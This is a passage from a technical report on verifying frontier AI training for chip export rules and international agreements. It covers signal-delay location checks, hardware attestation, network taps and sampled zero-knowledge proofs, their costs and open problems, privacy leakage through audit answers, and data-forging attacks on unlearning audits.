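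The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require signal-delay checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The objection seems right, and signal-delay checks have an advantage here because a verifier can run them at any hour without warning.

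In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but his account is easier to believe because Nvidia has decided to impose its own tracking on foreign customers.

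These checks don't show what a chip computes or for whom. A developer in one country can rent chips in another over the internet, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can use rented capacity to get around any verification that depends on location. Faisal reports that another of the three US bills, the AI Overwatch Act, covers remote use of advanced chips by Chinese firms.

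### Hardware attestation

A location check shows where a key is, but the verifier still has to connect that key to the training run, which attestation can do. The details differ between manufacturers, but the chain from the key to the signed report works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret device key, which it fuses into the circuit, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
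2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and refuses to run anything else.
3. The hardware hashes each piece of software before it runs and adds the result to a running fingerprint, $m_k = H(m_{k-1}, H(\text{code}_k))$. Changing one piece changes the fingerprint from then on, and software that loads later cannot reset it.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number $n$, so that the chip can't reuse an old report.
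5. The chip signs $n$, the fingerprint $m$ and a data field $x$ that the running program fills in. It signs with the device key or with a temporary key that the device key has certified.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate, the random number and a list of withdrawn certificates. It then compares $m$ with the fingerprint of the program it expects.

Ansari describes such a chain for Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip that has fused keys, accepts only signed firmware and sends its report to a protected area of the server's main processor for checking. The report is evidence of the chip's own firmware, while evidence of the training program has to come from the main processor.

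The data field $x$ can link attestation to a proof of training. Suppose the training program writes the commitment to its newest checkpoint into $x$ every hour. Each report then shows that a program with fingerprint $m$, on the machine with this key, output that commitment after the verifier sent $n$. The training proof shows that the declared steps lead from one commitment to the next, and a location check on the same key shows roughly where the machine is.

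With these reports, a buyer can no longer pass off a bought run as its own work, because the keys belong to the seller's chips and a register of chips would show that. A thief who has the trace can't get reports from the victim's chips for the thief's own random numbers.

A program that reads a finished checkpoint from a disc and writes its commitment into $x$ produces a genuine report, although the chip has only computed a hash. Someone the verifier trusts must therefore have read the program with fingerprint $m$ and confirmed that it computes the checkpoints itself.

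If the verifier trusts the hardware completely and has approved the program, the hardware's report is enough to show that the arithmetic is right, without a zero-knowledge proof. Producing the report also takes far less computation than a proof that needs a thousand times as much as the training. The reason to combine them is that they fail in different ways. If the owner extracts a key and forges reports, the verifier loses its evidence about the machine, place and time, but the proof still shows that the weights follow from the data. Genuine reports are still evidence that an approved program produced the weights if someone finds a flaw in the proof system.

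### Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier who relies on attestation has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys secret, keep no copies of the device keys and sign only honest firmware. The verifier also has to trust that the chip's design protects the device key from the chip's owner, who is the party under suspicion and has physical access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people with physical access to commercial secure hardware can extract its keys or read its protected memory.

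These features were designed to keep a cloud provider from reading its customers' data, not to stop a government from falsifying its own reports. Ansari considers the gap between commercial attestation and a version fit for treaties substantial but narrowing. Rather than tamper-proof chips, Ansari proposes the more modest goal of hardware that makes tampering visible to an inspector, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do. That requires inspectors who can visit and examine the chips.

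A Chinese regulator who receives a report from an American chip also has to trust an American company's keys, and an American regulator would face the same problem with a Huawei chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends that several countries jointly audit the software and hardware to rule out secret backdoors. It found that experts disagree on whether hardware checks between states can work. The most optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years, and the most pessimistic was that it is impossible.

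Long-lived hardware can also become insecure. Ansari notes that chips often have their cryptographic methods built in, so owners would have to replace the chips if someone broke one of those methods. Covering many chips at once is another open problem. Ansari cites an earlier report that Nvidia's protected mode did not cover work spread over several chips, though the company planned to add this in its next generation. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, and one chip's report is weak evidence about the rest.

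Separate devices can avoid some of these problems, because the verifier can choose who builds them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that data centres could add to existing machines. Such devices can sign their readings and report any interference, but they can't show what the chips computed. Matching records of network traffic to a proof provides better evidence of that ("Tying proofs to a physical training run"). Neither method covers chips that the developer never declared. Covering those requires an account of all the chips the developer could have used ("Showing that no other training took place").

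## Tying proofs to a physical training run

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on the chip's manufacturer, as attestation requires, can watch the cables between the developer's machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues built their June 2026 design around a device for this purpose, a network tap. The design exists only on paper, apart from some measurements of its parts. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
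2. The verifier picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves one training step on them.
3. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate values from every step, while the tap hashes the traffic between machines.
4. The verifier picks random steps, and the developer proves that the committed procedure leads to both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

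The proofs can also carry a running count of the arithmetic ("Counting training compute for a legal threshold").

### The committed specification

The procedure takes the form of a machine-readable specification of one complete training step. It lists each layer's operations and dimensions, the number format, the order in which the hardware adds numbers, the optimiser, the random seeds and the way the machines exchange data. It also names the arrays that the developer will hash. Before training, the developer publishes

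$$c = H\big(H(\text{spec}),\ \mathrm{root}(D),\ \mathrm{root}(W_0)\big),$$

where the two roots come from Merkle trees over the data and the starting weights.

The specification stays private. A public checking program reads it inside the proof and rejects any operation not on a short list of allowed operations. The same program works for every model, so verifiers need to examine it only once.

### Hashes published during training

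At every step, the developer's chips hash six arrays per layer: the layer's input, its output and four arrays from its attention mechanism. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, this amounts to about 35 gigabytes of values for a text of 2,048 tokens. The developer publishes only the hashes and links them into a chain, as a time-stamping service does with its roots:

$$a_t = H\big(a_{t-1},\ C_t,\ h_t,\ t\big).$$

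Here $C_t$ is the commitment to the values of step $t$, including the weights and the optimiser's state, and $h_t$ is the tap's fingerprint of the traffic in that step.

The verifier chooses a random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. After the last step, the verifier signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries that the developer has to prove. The developer therefore can't tell during training which steps it could safely falsify, and the commitment prevents the verifier from changing the selection afterwards.

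To prove a sampled step, the developer needs the weights from that step. One copy of 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes in BF16, and the design keeps the latest 100 copies, or 81 terabytes, which is modest for a frontier cluster. But if the seed stays secret until the end of the run, any step may be sampled. Copies from 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, not counting the optimiser's running averages. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between. Alternatively, the verifier could divide the run into windows, use a separate secret seed for each, and demand the proofs before the developer deletes that window's data.

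### The network tap

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the tap with a two-layer network split across two machines. The network predicts $w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, with $w_1 = 2$ on machine A and $w_2 = 3$ on machine B. The training example is $x = 1$ with a target of 5, and the learning rate is 0.1.

- Machine A computes $2 \cdot 1 = 2$, applies ReLU and sends 2 to machine B.
- Machine B predicts $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, so the error is 1 and the gradient for $w_2$ is $1 \cdot 2 = 2$.
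- Machine B sends $1 \cdot 3 = 3$ back to machine A, where the gradient for $w_1$ is $3 \cdot 1 = 3$.
- The new weights are $w_1 = 1.7$ and $w_2 = 2.8$.

A tap on the cable records a 2 going one way and a 3 coming back.

Without the tap, every commitment would come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could then publish consistent commitments for "phantom computations", a run that never took place. In the small network, for example, a target of 6 makes the error 0, so the weights never change. The developer could compute one step, copy its values a million times and claim a million steps, each of which would pass an arithmetic check. The tap would show no traffic matching the copied steps.

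This trick would not work with real training data, but a developer could compute a small declared run on a few chips while the rest of the cluster trained something else. The tap would then record messages that the declared run would not have produced.

The design has two versions of the tap. In the stronger one, the verifier installs its own physical device, which copies and hashes the passing traffic. In the other, a programmable network card in the developer's cluster hashes the traffic and attests to its own firmware. Developers could add the card to existing clusters sooner, but an attacker who compromises its firmware or supply chain can defeat it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the physical device necessary against well-resourced opponents such as states.

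The tap uses SHA-256 because network hardware can compute it very quickly, whereas Poseidon, a hash designed for proofs, is far too slow for network traffic. The developer uses Poseidon because proving one path through a Merkle tree takes about 1,500 equations with it, compared with about 150,000 with SHA-256. When the verifier samples a value that crossed the network, the developer has to open it in both trees.

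### What the first-step proof shows

Once the developer has published $c$, the verifier names random positions in the data set. The developer trains for one step on the examples at those positions, starting from $W_0$. It then proves that the examples come from the committed data, that the step follows the specification and that the resulting weights are $W_1$.

The verifier's choice works like a beacon value, so an accepted proof shows that someone computed a correct step after the challenge.

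The developer needs only the data, the weights and the specification to compute the step, so it could do so on rented chips in another country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore overstate what this proof shows when they say that it ties the procedure to the physical cluster.

The formal definition also requires the tap's fingerprint of the step's traffic to match. This shows that the right messages crossed the tapped cables, but not that the machines at either end computed them, since those machines could have received the messages from elsewhere and passed them on. Relaying messages this way would be easy for a single step but harder for a whole run. The machines in a modern training cluster exchange several hundred gigabytes a second, and the developer would have to bring in a similar volume over untapped cables, which inspectors could look for. The verifier would still need attestation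 to identify the chips.

The challenge can also show that the rest of the run is new, but only if the run continues from $W_1$. In the main description of the protocol, $W_1$ is the first link in the chain, so all later weights depend on the verifier's random choice and no old run can match them. In the formal definition, the challenge appears to be a separate exercise, because every batch comes from the developer's own seed and the run starts from $W_0$. A developer could then answer the challenge honestly and send the stored messages of an old run through the tapped cables. A working version of the protocol should prevent this by either continuing from $W_1$ or mixing the challenge into the training seed.

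### Proving a sampled step

When the verifier asks about a step, the developer's chips recompute it and pass the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The virtual machine doesn't repeat the training step. It runs the checking program, which tests whether the values are consistent with the commitments and with each other. For the message from machine A, the program does the following:

1. It checks that the private specification matches the hash in $c$.
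2. It checks that the input 1 and the weight 2 belong to the committed input and weights.
3. It recomputes $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ under BF16 rules and looks up $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$ in a table.
4. It checks that both results belong to the arrays that the developer hashed during training.
5. It checks that the same 2 appears in the tap's record, at the position in the message that the specification gives.

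In Llama 3.1, one entry of a typical matrix product is a sum of 16,384 products. Each multiply-and-add step takes about 90 equations to check, so one entry takes about 1.5 million equations. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the result has 33.5 million entries, which makes checking them all impractical. Freivalds's shortcut for verifying matrix products fails because of rounding, so the design checks a random sample of 4,605 entries.

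### The odds of getting caught

If a fraction $f$ of the entries is wrong and the verifier checks $k$ random ones, the chance of missing every error is $(1-f)^k$. With 1% of the entries wrong,

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

A developer who changes fewer entries is much more likely to escape detection. If only 1,000 of the 33.5 million entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has a 13% chance of including at least one of them. The design samples only 500 entries of each attention output, because these take more work to check. If 1% of an output's entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 0.7%.

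Sampling steps is a bigger weakness than sampling entries, because the verifier can check far fewer steps. The table covers a hypothetical run of a million steps, of which the verifier fully checks 1,000.

| False steps | Chance that the sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.0043% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 37% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the 1% case, $0.99^{1000} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-5}$, as their reference point and describe the protocol as detection-grade rather than cryptographically certain. They also say that the probability of catching a single bad step is about $k/T$, or 0.1% here, where $k$ is the number of sampled steps and $T$ is the length of the run.

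A single false step can defeat the purpose of the audit. The developer could train a different model on chips outside the tapped cluster, load its weights at one step and continue honestly from there. Every later step would follow correctly from the one before. The verifier would easily spot the false step if it checked that step, but the chance of that is only 1 in 1,000. Proving every step with recursion would close this gap, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it as a possible upgrade. At their estimated price of $14,000 per step, however, proving a run of 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion.

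Honest developers could fail verification because of hardware errors. Chips occasionally return a wrong value without any warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run of 10 million chip-hours. If the verifier samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps, the sample will contain between one and ten of the errors on average. When the developer recomputes those steps, the values won't match the published hashes, which the protocol counts as a failure. An honest developer would therefore probably fail at least one check. If the verifier forgives a few failures, a dishonest developer could pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults, because nobody has a reliable test to tell the two apart.

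### What the tap cannot see

The tap records only traffic between servers. Frontier servers typically contain eight AI chips, which exchange data within the server over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Developers often split individual matrices across those eight chips, and the tap misses the messages this produces. It also records nothing from a training job that fits in one server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that secure hardware inside the chips could hash the internal traffic, but current chips lack the interface and speed to do this, and it would bring back the dependence on the manufacturer.

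In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered taps on the connections of individual chips. These would reveal much more than taps between servers, but installing them would mean modifying proprietary, tightly integrated hardware that carries terabytes a second. Taps between servers are easier to build, but Baker and colleagues think they may only supplement other checks, rather than provide a guarantee on their own, because they capture limited data. They say the general problem of using tapped data to verify that a cluster ran only the declared code is unsolved.

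Even the traffic that passes the tap is hard to interpret. Nvidia's communication software, NCCL, splits arrays into pieces, and some of its messages contain partial sums rather than entries of any committed array. The layout changes with the software's settings, and Nvidia does not guarantee any particular layout. The verifier therefore needs an agreed rule for matching each byte on the cable to an array entry, which would require a modified version of NCCL, an extra layer of software or help from Nvidia. Baker and colleagues note that tapped data is useful only if it is unencrypted or the developer shares the key within a protected environment.

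The device also has to hash data as fast as the link carries it. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes a second, while Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card can hash about 10. Specialised chips could probably hash data this fast, but an open, formally verified tap at this speed doesn't exist yet. Xia and colleagues also list committing to data as it passes through the network as an open problem.

Both sides have to trust the tap. The verifier needs to know that the developer hasn't tampered with it or learned to forge its fingerprints. The security analysis by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumes this and does not cover collusion between the developer and whoever controls the tap. The developer needs to know that the tap keeps no copies of the traffic, which can include the model's weights.

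### The dispute over cost

Earlier work on verification mostly dismissed proofs for frontier training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, called cryptographic methods "nonviable" for checking that large training runs follow rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the estimate of a 500,000-fold cost increase to Baker and colleagues, but they themselves estimate that verification would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1.

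The earlier estimate is for a proof of the entire computation, while the 2026 design needs little computation because it leaves almost all of the training unproved. The 2026 figures therefore give no reason to think that a complete proof is practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that one graphics card can prove a million equations a second, which is enough for about 11,000 multiplications and additions. During training, the same card does more than 100 trillion of them a second. At that rate, a complete floating-point proof would take roughly ten billion times as much computation as the training.

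Other methods can sample too. Shavit proposed that developers store a transcript of each training run and that a small, isolated cluster trusted by both sides rerun random segments. Instead of a tap, the chips' firmware would hash the weights in memory at random times. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the AI safety research institute MIRI, combines network taps with random sampling. Its tentative plan A is rerunning in isolated facilities, and its tentative plan B is zero-knowledge proofs, if they mature.

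If a run of 100,000 steps costs $100 million, rerunning one step costs about $1,000, while proving it costs an estimated $14,000. But a proof lets the developer keep the weights and data on its own machines. This could be decisive for two rival states that can't agree on a shared cluster, though they have little reason to wait for proofs if they can agree on one.

### Measurements and estimates

Most of the 2026 cost figures are estimates. The table uses a training budget of $100 million.

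| Item | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured for a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; an existing version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing 100 copies of the weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs of sampled computations | About 0.33%, or $326,000 | Estimate from assumed proving speed and equation counts |
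| Network taps | Not included | No cost estimate |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their proving speed may be optimistic. The number of equations per multiplication and addition could also be anywhere from 50 to 150 rather than 90. But provers are getting faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how, over the past two years, researchers have narrowed the gap between running a model and proving its output.

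The $326,000 price for proofs covers too few full-step proofs to achieve the high detection rate. It pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of part of a layer, 100 checks of six layers in a row and only ten proofs of a full step. If 1% of the steps are false, ten random steps have about a 10% chance of including one of them. The smaller checks would catch a step that is wrong throughout but would probably miss an error confined to one operation. Reaching the miss probability of $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ against such errors takes 1,000 full-step proofs, which would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a range of $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 challenges in the worst case, but leave it out of their total. A verifier who cares only about the amount of computation could use far fewer checks.

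Even $14,000 per step looks too low. The estimate assumes a step with 2,048 tokens, so each entry of a weight gradient is a sum of 2,048 products. Llama 3.1 took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. At the usual six operations per weight and token, a run of 100,000 steps would process about 156 million tokens per step. Checking one gradient entry summed over all those tokens would take 14 billion equations instead of 184,000. If the verifier checked 4,605 entries for every weight matrix, one full step would cost more than $30 million to prove. The verifier could check a random part of the batch instead, but it could then miss errors in the rest, and the published bound does not account for this.

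### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and call three of them critical: a faster deterministic method for computing attention, the rule for matching traffic to arrays, and a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that produces the gradients. They rate the backpropagation proof as the highest risk. The goal is to produce one for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with at least a million parameters, and for the gradients in the proof to match those from the hardware bit for bit. A fundamental obstacle to this proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

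Their summary's claim that nobody has proved backpropagation at a million parameters is too broad. Sun and colleagues did so for a network ten times that size, and Kaizen has done it too. Both used fixed-point numbers and networks simpler than a full language model. Nobody has shown a proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that the chips use. A million parameters is also very few for a language model, since Llama 3.1 has about 400,000 times as many.

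The basic design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network that varies with the data. Developers also train them further with reinforcement learning on text the models produce, and increasingly spread training over several data centres. The design needs extensions for all three, which are still among the open problems.

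Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, in mid-2029, and that purpose-built verification chips will take six to ten years. The shorter estimate depends on coordinated progress on the open problems, and the project still seems small. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding request by one of the designers, asks for about $8,000 a month for theoretical work while an implementation team builds prototypes. According to the request, the project is most likely to fail because no protocol turns out to be both affordable and robust against attack.

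## Private inputs: what stays hidden and what must be disclosed

A developer that allows a network tap on its cables has to trust the device with traffic that can include the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof requires no such trust, because its zero-knowledge property limits what a verifier can learn from it. That property covers only the proof, so private facts can still leak through the statement being proved and through the developer's answers to auditors.

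### The simulator

Full zero knowledge requires a simulator for every efficient verifier $V^*$, including one that breaks the rules of the protocol. The verifier's view consists of every message it receives and its own random choices. For every $V^*$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for every pair $(s, z) \in R$,

$$\mathrm{View}_{V^*}\big(P(s, z)\big) \approx S(s).$$

Here $P$ is the prover, and $\approx$ again means that no efficient observer can tell the two sides apart.

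In the colouring protocol, the simulator guesses which line the verifier will ask about. It commits to two different random colours at the ends of that line and to an arbitrary colour everywhere else. If the verifier asks about the guessed line, the simulator opens the two commitments. Otherwise it rewinds the verifier to the start of the round and guesses again. In a network with ten lines, each round takes about ten attempts. The transcript looks real, although the simulator never had a valid colouring. A cheating prover can't do this because it can't rewind a real verifier.

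### What the statement gives away

The simulator receives $s$ for free, so the definition does nothing to protect whatever $s$ reveals. Suppose the developer of the one-weight model publishes the final weight, 0.72, rather than a commitment to it, and everyone knows that the data are two pairs of single digits. Two steps from a weight of 0 lead to 0.72 exactly when

$$x_1 y_1\,(10 - x_2^2) + 10\,x_2 y_2 = 72.$$

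Only 34 of the 10,000 possible data sets satisfy this equation. An outsider can work that out without ever looking at the proof.

The statements proved in practice usually hide the weights but reveal much else. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a proof system for auditing image classifiers and recommender systems. ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the architecture. It publishes a commitment to every training example and proves training one batch at a time, so outsiders can count the examples and the training steps.

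A developer can hide the exact values of some of these numbers, for instance by padding the data set with blank entries that the relation ignores. Hiding the architecture is harder if the public checking program encodes it. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues puts the architecture in a private specification and publishes only its hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* suggests that a regulator could instead check the proofs in private and issue a certificate. Everyone else would then have to trust the regulator.

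### How answers add up

Each answer to an auditor's question is another statement to prove, and it becomes public. Suppose a hospital has committed to 5,000 patient records and proves that 41 of them mention HIV. A week later, it proves that 40 do, excluding those of 58-year-old men from a certain village. Anyone who knows the only such man among the patients can now infer that his record mentions HIV. The two answers reveal this even though both proofs are perfectly zero-knowledge, since a simulator given the numbers 41 and 40 could have produced them.

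The answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to $2^n$ possibilities. Once the final weight has narrowed the one-weight data to 34 candidates, six well-chosen questions are enough to identify the right one.

The developer should therefore work out what the answers to all the questions would reveal together. It can also refuse a question, although the refusal may itself reveal something. Or it can add random noise to the answers, but then the auditor needs evidence that the developer generated the noise honestly.

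### ZkAudit: commit first, answer later

ZkAudit lets a developer answer questions that nobody had thought of when training took place.

1. The developer commits to each training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the examples.
3. The developer trains from random weights or a public model, proves every step and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
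4. Later, someone sends a question in the form of a function $F$ of the data and weights. The developer publishes the value of $F$ with a proof that it computed $F$ on the committed data and weights.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider who knows the test data in advance can choose its training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit and then fails on new data. An auditor should therefore draw fresh test data after the developer has committed, and should not reuse it.

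Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured three kinds of audit and converted the computing time into cloud prices.

| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly a recommender ranks one film, to within 5 or 1 percentage points | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Copyright | How similar each of 1,020 training images is to a rights holder's image | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How a recommender would behave after training on changed inputs | $8,456 |

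The counterfactual audit takes so long because the developer has to prove training twice. Proving a training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the numbers, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. On three image data sets, the fixed-point models were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

The copyright audit costs about 10 cents per image, so auditing a billion images would cost about $100 million. The audit covers only the committed images. If training started from a public model, that model may have been trained on the rights holder's picture before the developer committed to any data.

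### Fixed data and authentic data

A commitment fixes the data, but a developer can just as easily commit to pirated, invented or incomplete data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit's guarantees do not cover manipulated data, and suggest combining ZkAudit with tools that prove where the data came from and how the developer prepared it.

The same gap exists wherever a proof concerns a record in someone's database. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. The proof concerns the amount the agent committed to, which may differ from the one on file. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the prover next to the database and have the database sign the commitment. Alternatively, attestation can show that a known program read the value.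 Gopalakrishna ties the attestation to the proof so that nobody can swap either one, but has tested this only with a mock attestation authority.

For training data, the source can sign each item $d_i$ before the developer receives it. The relation then gains one condition per item:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\ d_i,\ \mathsf{sig}_i) = 1.$$

If the developer makes up an item, it has no valid signature and the proof fails. The *Framework* describes a proposal of this kind for fine-tuning. It also discusses C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of where a media file came from. Several camera makers support C2PA, and its records can include whether the creator allows developers to train on the file. A relation can check that entry too, so a proof can show that every item carries a signed permission.

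Cropping a signed photograph while preparing the data invalidates the signature, so the developer has to prove that it made only permitted edits to a signed original. According to the *Framework*, an early system took 306 seconds to prove this for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, while a newer one for blacking out parts of very large images takes less than a second. The *Framework* still describes fully verifiable data processing as an unsolved problem.

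Signatures on individual records don't show that the data are complete. If a hospital signs 5,000 records one by one, the developer can leave out the records of the 300 patients whose treatment failed. The hospital can prevent this by signing the Merkle root of the full set together with the number of records. Any errors in the records would remain.

### A bank's records

Some data owners want to know whether a developer used their data without permission. At Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, designed a protocol for a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. Handing the records to an auditor could itself break EU data protection law, so the protocol works with commitments:

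1. The bank publishes a commitment to its records called a zero-knowledge set. It allows proofs that a given record is or isn't in the set, without revealing any other record.
2. The company commits to its training data, trains a linear or logistic regression and proves every step.
3. The auditor takes the company's commitment to each training example and checks whether that example is in the bank's set.

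The same check can show that a developer had permission, if every example turns out to be in a set of licensed records.

Sharma tested the protocol on a public data set about credit card customers. It recognised every record from the bank and none from elsewhere. Proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds and checking the proof about half a second. The membership check adds 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per example, or just over two minutes and 600 megabytes for 30,000 records.

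The protocol's main weakness is that it doesn't prove the company used the same data for the training proof and the membership check. The company commits to its data separately for each, by column (such as all the incomes) for the training proof and by individual customer for the membership check. A dishonest company, which the protocol is meant to catch, could therefore train on the bank's records and submit harmless ones for the membership check. Sharma assumes that the two sets of data match and makes proving it the top priority for future work.

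Even then, the check would find only exact matches, so changing an account balance by one cent would hide a record. The bank and the company would also have to turn the same record into the same commitment, which seems to rule out using a random string known only to the company. Anyone who can guess a complete record could then test the guess against the commitment, as with a bare hash.

### Classifiers and inspectors

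Detecting altered copies requires a similarity test. Inside the proof, ZkAudit's copyright audit extracts features from each training image and compares them with those of the protected work. A developer could run a public classifier in the same way, for example to show that no text in its data scores above a threshold for medical records. The proof would show that the classifier gave these scores, but someone would have to measure the classifier's error rate separately. Because the classifier is public, the developer can also run it privately and rewrite items until they pass.

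When no automatic test is good enough, the developer can open its commitments to an inspector, who confirms that the data match $c_D$, reads them and signs a report. Reading a random sample is often enough to detect a violation if many entries break a rule, but it would almost certainly miss a single pirated novel in a large data set. Once the inspector has read the data, only law and trust can keep them confidential.

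### One model, many data sets

The verifier may also want to know that the developer used no other data, but the weights can't show this because different data can produce the same weights. In the one-weight model, the single example $(1, 7.2)$ has a gradient of $-7.2$ at the starting weight of 0, so one step leads to 0.72. So does one step on $(2, 3.6)$, or on any other pair whose product is 7.2. A developer that trained on $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ can therefore commit to $(1, 7.2)$ afterwards and validly prove that one training step on it gives 0.72. That statement is true, but it is not evidence that the developer never used $(1, 2)$.

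This matters for people who ask a developer to delete their data, as EU law allows. Removing the influence of certain examples from a trained model is called machine unlearning. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that neither the weights nor a full log of the training run can prove that unlearning happened. A dishonest developer can leave the model unchanged and edit the log, replacing each batch that contains the example it was asked to delete with another that produces almost the same update.

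Large batches make this easier. Let $\bar g$ be the average update over a batch of $b$ random examples, $\mu$ the average over the whole population and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the updates from single examples. Then

$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two batches within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so with large enough batches, almost any batch can replace any other. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the weights after a forged step differed from the real ones by about $10^{-6}$.

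They concluded that a developer can make auditable claims only about the algorithm it ran, and suggested supporting such claims with verifiable computation.

### How exact a forgery has to be

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that existing forgeries produce errors too large to fool a careful verifier. They compared these errors with the small differences that arise when a training step is honestly recomputed. When they replaced whole batches, the forgery errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones at 32-bit and standard 16-bit precision, and about 100 times larger at BF16. At BF16, however, replacing a single example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the honest ones. This exception matters because a deletion request may concern just one example.

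The verifier also has to choose how much error to accept when repeating a training step. In one test by Suliman and colleagues, repeating a step on the same chip gave errors of about $10^{-8}$, while repeating it on another type of chip gave errors of up to $10^{-6}$. A strict tolerance would therefore reject some honest developers. Suliman and colleagues cite earlier work by Baluta and colleagues, who accept no error and proved that existing forging methods can't meet that standard. Suliman and colleagues consider the standard unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware.

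A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids the argument about tolerance, because its equations either hold exactly or fail. Rounding can still help a forger. If the proof keeps weights to two decimals, the example $(1, 7.23)$ gives a weight of 0.723, which also rounds to 0.72.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. For linear regression, the set of examples whose gradient matches a given one to within $\varepsilon$ has a volume roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, or smaller. In the one-weight model at a weight of 0, these examples are the points with $|xy - 7.2| \le \varepsilon$, a thin strip along a curve. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 10, a random point lands in the strip about once in 1,900 tries. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

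The calculation is more convincing than the inference, because a forger doesn't have to search at random. It can choose $x = 2$ and compute $y = 3.6$, which gives an ordinary-looking example. Finding natural-looking substitutes is much harder for images. Suliman and colleagues suspect that an exact substitute with valid pixel values may be infeasible to compute even for simple models, but nobody has proved this. If the data are hidden, the verifier can run statistical tests on them only inside a proof or through an inspector.

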